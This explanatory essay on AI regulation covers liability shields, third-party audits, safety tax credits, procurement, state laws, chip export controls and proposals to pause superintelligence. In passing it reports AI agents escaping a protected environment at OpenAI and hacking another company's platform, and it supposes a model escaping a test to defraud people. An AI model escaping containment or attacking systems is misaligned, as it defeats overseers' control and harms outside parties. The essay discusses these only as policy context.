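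Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and intelligence has even more uses than a telephone, so almost any harm might be traced back to the developer. Lawsuits would also leave judges and juries to write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived. One weakness in the comparison is that a phone company does not shape what callers say, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests.

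The shield would not cover everything. Ball accepts that a developer could and probably should be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

Nuclear companies and gun makers have defended their legal protections for decades, and AI developers would probably do the same. They would have less reason to defend strict audits. If the private bodies grew lenient, the public would have given up some of its right to sue and received little in return.

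California has adopted part of this idea. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A companion law creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The state must certify the first organizations by January 1, 2028. The non-profit Fathom (2026), where Ball was a fellow when writing the framework, sponsored the bill. In a November press release, Fathom reports that Newsom has published a roadmap for putting the new AI laws into effect.

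The California scheme is voluntary, as Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* notes, so developers need a reason to join. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits, much as Ball proposed. Developers could also have a reason to join if customers preferred certified models, as shoppers prefer appliances with the Energy Star label. An Illinois law of July 2026 instead requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

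### Paying developers to be safer

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes rewarding safety instead of punishing its absence. Companies would get tax credits for safety research, and customers would get a credit of perhaps 10% of the price when they buy certified AI services. Developers with good safety records would get priority for government contracts. About three organizations a year would receive a presidential medal, on condition that they publish some of their methods.

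The political argument for a credit is that no senator has to defend a restriction on American companies. Arbel answers the complaint that rich developers don't need the money by arguing that a credit can change what they do with their next team of engineers. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, gave the team 1 to 2%. The model for the credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which led well-funded drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected.

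A safety subsidy may pay for ordinary AI research, partly because many safety tests also measure general ability. Arbel replies that auditors could check the claims, and that developers already have strong reasons to improve their models, so they don't need elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy.

But a developer could simply claim the credit for research it would have done anyway. Suppose it spends $400 million a year on safety research, and a 25% credit leads it to spend $440 million. If the credit applies to all of that spending, taxpayers pay $110 million for $40 million of extra research. If it applies only to the increase, they pay $10 million.

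Arbel's favorite precedent is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let other carmakers copy. The belt helped give Volvo a reputation for safety. But Ford had promoted seat belts in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet, and US law did not require belts in new cars until 1968. The story supports paying for the invention of safety methods but gives less reason to think the market will spread them.

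A tax credit for AI developers would be politically fragile, since corporate tax breaks did badly in Haselswerdt's study. A few very rich companies might barely notice a modest credit and so have little reason to fight for it. A credit for customers would have many more defenders, but it would also cost more, which would make Congress more likely to cut it when it needed savings.

### When rewards work better than punishments

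*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to compare rewards and punishments in a technology race. Two developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions and moves one step, or skips them and moves s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer that wins by skipping precautions loses everything with probability p.

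If the prize is much larger than any other gain, and half of it counts as 1, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn s(1 − p) each. The safe pair does better when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the race and earns nothing, while the unsafe one earns 2s(1 − p). Adding up the earnings against a safe rival and an unsafe one gives 1 for a safe developer and 3s(1 − p) for an unsafe one, so safe conduct spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

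If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these formulas give three ranges:

| Chance that skipping precautions ends in disaster | Better for the developers together | What they end up doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Skipping them | Skipping them |
| 33% to 78% | Taking them | Skipping them |
| Above 78% | Taking them | Taking them |

Only the middle range needs intervention. In Han and colleagues' model, a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Doing either also slows the developer that intervenes.

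A reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 steps and the recipient gains 3, developers that give rewards have an advantage over unsafe ones once the risk passes 44% instead of 78%. Punishment can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. In the middle range, it usually reduced unsafe conduct at least as well as rewards did, except where rewards slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more.

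Below 33%, however, effective punishment also discouraged fast work that was worth its risk, whereas rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore favor rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments once it is clearly dangerous.

Applying this to government policy requires some caution, because rival developers, not a state, provide the incentives in the model. The model's disaster also harms only the developer, which loses only its winnings. If outsiders would suffer too, skipping precautions benefits society over a smaller range than the table shows, and the case for starting with rewards is weaker.

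### The government as a customer

Presidents have changed the federal rules for buying AI to suit their priorities. The Biden administration issued guidance in 2024 that told agencies to manage risks to safety and rights when they bought AI. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. That July, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

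States can set conditions too. California recently tightened its purchasing rules so that companies seeking state contracts must address risks such as bias and harmful content, according to StateScoop.

A dispute in early 2026 showed that a government can also use its purchasing power against safety limits. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

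Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

Arbel cites the dispute as evidence of how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. But the contract was a small part of Anthropic's business, and the larger threat was that other customers would have to drop its products. A procurement standard encourages companies to supply whatever the buyer wants, and an army may want fewer restrictions. The Energy Star order worked partly because saving power also saved agencies money. An AI safety standard would need to benefit the agencies buying AI in a similar way, or be set by a statute that the next president could not cancel.

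### What industry pressure has changed so far

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, combined channeling with a prohibition. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and the state could have sued those that didn't. It would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such a disaster.

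OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed the bill. In August legislators removed a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic, which had asked for such changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill in September anyway, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

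Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the law and that legislators gave up liability provisions to pass it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell found that late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, which now mainly covers employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks.

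New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

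Industry pressure thus removed channeling provisions as well as bans, leaving mostly a duty to disclose. Disclosure may still be a useful start, because legislators have since added to it. Illinois introduced compulsory audits less than a year after SB 53. When Newsom signed the audit laws in September 2026, he cited concerns raised by recent incidents.

Companies have also tried to get federal law to override state AI rules. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, in the same budget bill that cut the clean energy credits. The Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration tried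 to pressure states with a conditional subsidy.

The industry is divided, however. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Callander hoped that AI companies might lobby against one another in this way. But Anthropic's rivals could reasonably suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that suit its own methods.

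The states kept legislating through 2026, while Newsom called for strong national rules. If Congress instead displaced state AI laws without replacing them, Illinois's audits and California's disclosure duties would both end. Depending on the wording, victims might also lose many of the claims they can now bring under state law.

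## Prohibitions and pauses for frontier AI

Audits, insurance and tax credits are meant to make companies more careful, but they still let them build stronger models. Some people think superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work, is too dangerous for that approach. They want governments to forbid its development until scientists can show that it is safe.

### The argument from irreversible harm

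The argument for a ban has three steps:

1. Some harms from AI may be impossible to undo or compensate, so an incentive that works through later payment would come too late.
2. Nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence, so governments have nothing to channel companies towards.
3. Companies must therefore stop until someone shows that going on is safe.

Lawsuits can't address a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to compensate. Taxes, subsidies and insurance premiums change what a company earns before anything goes wrong, but setting them requires an estimate of the risk. Suppose a government values the possible loss at $1,000 trillion and taxes each training run by the expected harm. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the tax is $10 trillion, which amounts to a ban. If the chance is 0.01%, the tax is $100 billion, which a very rich company might pay. Experts'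 estimates of the risk differ by more than this factor of 100.

How strongly companies resist a ban depends partly on what it leaves them to sell. DuPont gave up CFCs more easily because it expected to sell other refrigerants. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes prohibiting a runaway advance to superintelligence but only managing the powerful general models that already exist. AI companies would lose a future business but could keep selling their current products.

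The third step puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Congress did with PCBs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The prohibition would end once both conditions held, so it is a moratorium, though possibly a very long one. In March 2023 the institute had asked for a six-month pause on training any model stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but no leading developer paused.

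Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade. If a ban delayed those cures, people would die who could have been saved. Supporters of a ban can reply that extinction would kill far more people, and that existing models can still help with medical research. The disagreement is mainly about how likely extinction is and how much a delay would reduce that risk.

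### The argument from foreign rivals

Aguirre accepts that a ban in one country would not be enough, because a company could move its work elsewhere, and so wants an international agreement. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible, and would be undesirable because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

Companies have used the same rivalry to argue against much milder rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government in March 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to win the race, and argues that it rests on three false promises:

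- **A lasting lead.** AI capabilities spread too fast for one. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, as environmental standards helped create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.
- **More security.** Without safeguards, both countries become more exposed to disinformation, biological weapons and, eventually, AI systems that nobody can control.

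The first point also weakens the case for a ban in one country. If rivals catch up within months, they would probably build the forbidden model soon after the country with the ban would have. But a country that paused and changed its mind could also catch up quickly, so it would lose less by pausing than the usual argument assumes.

Abiri's second point applies to well-designed rules that let companies keep developing AI. A ban on training stronger models slows that development by definition. The article's argument is therefore stronger against opponents of testing and disclosure than against opponents of a ban, and Abiri concludes by favoring stronger regulation that channels innovation.

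### Defining the forbidden model and finding it

Aguirre says that the definition of a forbidden activity should be as crisp as possible, but nobody can measure superintelligence before a company has built it. Most proposals therefore limit the computation used to train a model. Officials can count computation, though it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a company could reach the forbidden level after three years with an eighth of the original limit. A fixed limit would therefore suffer from drift, and a regulator would have to keep lowering it against the opposition of companies just below it. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training doesn't restrict.

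Detection is easier than it was for biological weapons, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips. Aguirre compares these chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make, and proposes building controls into the chips. These controls could report a chip's location and block connections to chips outside an approved group. They could also stop the chip after a licensed amount of computation unless a regulator renewed its permission, so the regulator could shut down a dangerous model by letting the permission expire.

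The approach works only on chips that have these controls. Millions of chips without them are already in use, and a government that makes its own chips could leave the controls out.

### The EU's banned AI practices

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has prohibited several uses of AI since February 2025. For example, companies may not build face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. They also may not use AI to read employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The police may not use live face recognition in public places, but governments won exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. The pressure for those exceptions came largely from interior ministries, which wanted the technology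 for reasons other than profit.

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualized images of real women and children. The EU then added a ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission.

The same amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Companies that sell these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Most of the duties were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on December 2, 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, were delayed by a year to August 2, 2028.

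The EU thus added a prohibition and delayed a set of conditions in the same law, which is the opposite of what the claim about channeling predicts. The likely reason is that few respectable companies will defend a nudification app, whereas the high-risk duties fall on banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe, who complained that the technical standards weren't ready. None of the EU's bans stops a company from training a more capable model, so their survival is weak evidence of how a ban on superintelligence would fare.

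### US controls on chip exports

US controls on AI chip sales to China are a better test, because they cost one of the world's richest companies a lot of money.

| Date | What the US government did | Effect on the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Forbade unlicensed sales of the best AI chips to China | Created it |
| October 2023 | Added slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the first rule | Tightened it |
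| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next attempt at a permitted chip | Tightened it |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue | Loosened it |
| December 2025 | Announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the government | Loosened it further |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls were handing the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, and met President Trump shortly before the reversal in July 2025. The 2025 deals let approved buyers get the chip if Nvidia paid, which turned part of the ban into a charge. But the charge doesn't reward safer behavior. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H200s and other chips.

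The export controls had some defenders in industry. In 2025 Microsoft supported a Senate proposal to make chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers first. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain most from keeping Nvidia out of China, but they have no influence in Washington.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated"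 supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, described three ways around the chip export rules (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Buyers can smuggle the chips, order them through companies in third countries, or leave them in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand and use them over the internet. Remote use is the hardest for customs officers to stop because no chip crosses a Chinese border.

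Senators also pressed Huang on how many chips had reached China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines what the hearing left unanswered. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. Even the higher figures would leave Chinese developers with far fewer advanced chips than American developers, so the ban probably slowed them, though the performance gap that Abiri cites still shrank.

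Congress may still tighten the controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators from both parties criticized Nvidia, and that the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. But the president has twice shown he can loosen the controls without Congress.

### Approval before training and release

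Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. Approval is a kind of licence, so it counts as channeling as long as some company can meet the terms.

The United States adopted the approach for drugs after a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for sore throats after checking only its flavor, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that drugs worked.

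*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the system that the Federal Aviation Administration uses for new aircraft designs. It would apply to any model that needs more than a set amount of computation:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its abilities will grow, and proves that agreed security measures are in place. The regulator then authorizes training.
2. During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
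3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets conditions for its use and for continued monitoring.

The difficulties *Certified Safe* identifies include writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably test them. Drug regulators can give a medicine to volunteers and count who recovers, but AI researchers have no equally reliable test of whether a model would escape human control. Developers could also break the rule by using an unapproved model inside the company, where outsiders can't see it.

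Drug approval has lasted nearly 90 years and has become stricter, partly because established drug companies benefit when competitors must prove their claims too. It also shows how much regulators rely on learning from accidents. The deaths in 1937 led to a better law, but nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Approval can also weaken without a change in the law. The aviation agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

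### Amodei's plan for legislation

In November 2026 Amodei outlined frontier AI laws that would combine approval with a short, repeated moratorium. The table follows the account by technology commentator Parekh in *AI* (2026) and adds the waiting period that VandeHei and Allen describe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

| Part of the plan | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Developers would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally |
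| Testing and auditing | Agencies, or bodies they license, would test for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks; the government could block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's would check safety practices, as examiners do in banks |
| Speed limit | Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next |
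| Pacing | An agency would stop models that reach a set level of ability without matching safeguards |

The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same, faster than people can follow. It treats careful and careless companies alike, whereas the pacing rule gives companies more reason to compete on safety, because one with better safeguards could move to the next level sooner. Amodei had also considered limiting the computation companies use to make models more capable, but now prefers the pacing rule because it rewards safety. Parekh observes that testing and pacing together come close to a licence to train.

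Anthropic has started a voluntary version of the waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between this and the longer period Amodei himself recommends to pressure from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks even the longer period is the wrong response. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car rather than slow down a little. If superintelligence is six generations of models away, as Häggström supposes it might be, Anthropic's waiting period would add 84 days in all, and the one Amodei recommends would add between 360 and 540.

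OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman named no government role or means of enforcement. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September.

### The charge of regulatory capture

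Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 40% for one with $50 million.

A law could exempt small companies by covering only the most capable models. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Sacks's objection applies more strongly as a law covers more models.

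A company seeking protection would not usually request parts of this plan. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. An agency that stops models at a set level of ability would also stop the leading company first, letting its competitors catch up. Still, existing developers would know the rules and the regulators better than any newcomer. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shares the concern from the left, arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not devise it.

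Companies' support has not produced a law. The heads of the leading companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 and signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that month. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. A company risks little by asking for regulation it doesn't expect to get, so the industry's support won't really be tested until Congress considers a specific bill.

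### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking a freeze on frontier AI that Congress has not enacted. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident that July in which hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence. The groups also rely on warnings about catastrophe from the companies' own executives.

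The groups want an injunction rather than damages, meaning a court order to stop. Courts traditionally grant injunctions where money would not repair the harm, so the remedy fits the argument from irreversible harm. But the groups have to persuade a judge that a general California law on unfair business practices forbids a kind of research that no legislature has banned. An injunction would also bind only the companies they sued, and a higher court could suspend it while those companies appealed. By mid-November no court had ruled on the claims.

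### Who would defend an AI ban?

A ban on training stronger models would cost the leading developers and Nvidia the most. Developers that are behind could gain by catching up to the limit, and firms that test or secure existing models would have steady work. But a developer near the limit would soon want it raised, so these companies would be unreliable defenders of a long ban. Employees who fear their own companies' products might be more reliable, though they could lose their jobs for speaking out.

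Voters are another possible source of support for restrictions on frontier AI. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, the buildings that house AI chips, by CNBC's count. Opponents of data centers won nearly every vote, and the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Parekh adds that candidates for governor who favored tougher rules on data centers won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

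Opponents of the data centers mainly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. They organized because these problems were local and visible, and they have no such reason to defend a ban on superintelligence. Many of them might drop their objections if a company promised to pay for its own power and water, and a developer that loses a vote in one county can build in another. Local opposition can make computing power scarcer and more expensive, but it can't stop a particular model. It could help protect a national ban if politicians linked the two issues, since the companies building data centers would also oppose the ban.

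### How a treaty could fail inside China

An international ban would also need defenders, or at least reliable enforcement, in China. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on superintelligence, with a treaty and national regulators that are independent of politicians. A Chinese regulator is unlikely to be independent, because in a one-party state it answers to officials who may want a domestic company to win.

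Local governments can also weaken enforcement. After China's central government ordered cuts in air pollution in 2013, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspectors. Provinces that see an AI company as a source of growth and prestige might protect it in the same way. The company could also train several models just below the limit and combine them, or use chips that regulators don't know about.

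China's civil nuclear industry offers a more promising model. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese sites under a treaty and works with national bodies that are competent but not independent of the Communist Party. An AI treaty could also rely on what foreign inspectors can verify, so it would matter less whether the domestic regulator was free from pressure.

The largest problem is that a government's interests can change after it signs. While China depends on foreign chips, access to them gives it a reason to comply, much as access to the CFC market gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Smuggling and relaxed export controls weaken that incentive, and it will disappear if China can make enough advanced chips itself. The United States could also break the agreement. It has the leading companies, so it perhaps has the most to gain from doing so, and its states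 compete for AI investment. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

### When a short ban would be worth having

Earlier bans suggest that a prohibition on frontier AI might last only a few years, but it could still reduce the danger if safety research caught up in the meantime. Suppose an American company would build superintelligence now with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and two more years of research would cut that chance to 6%. Suppose also that a less careful foreign rival would run a 15% risk if it built superintelligence first during a two-year American pause.

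| Chance that the rival gets there first | Risk of catastrophe with the pause | Risk without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6% | 10% |
| 25% | 8.25% | 10% |
| 60% | 11.4% | 10% |

With these invented figures, the pause reduces the risk as long as the rival's chance of winning is below about 44%. An agreement with the rival would make a pause more attractive even if both sides expected the agreement to break down eventually.

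The benefit of a ban also depends on what companies do during it. If they keep buying chips and preparing larger training runs, they could make a sudden jump when the ban ends, leaving less time to notice problems. A ban that also limited the growth of computing power would reduce that danger, but Nvidia would fight it harder.

Work done during a pause can outlast it. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Governments could use a longer pause to put evaluators inside companies and tracking devices in chips, and both would remain in place after the pause ended.
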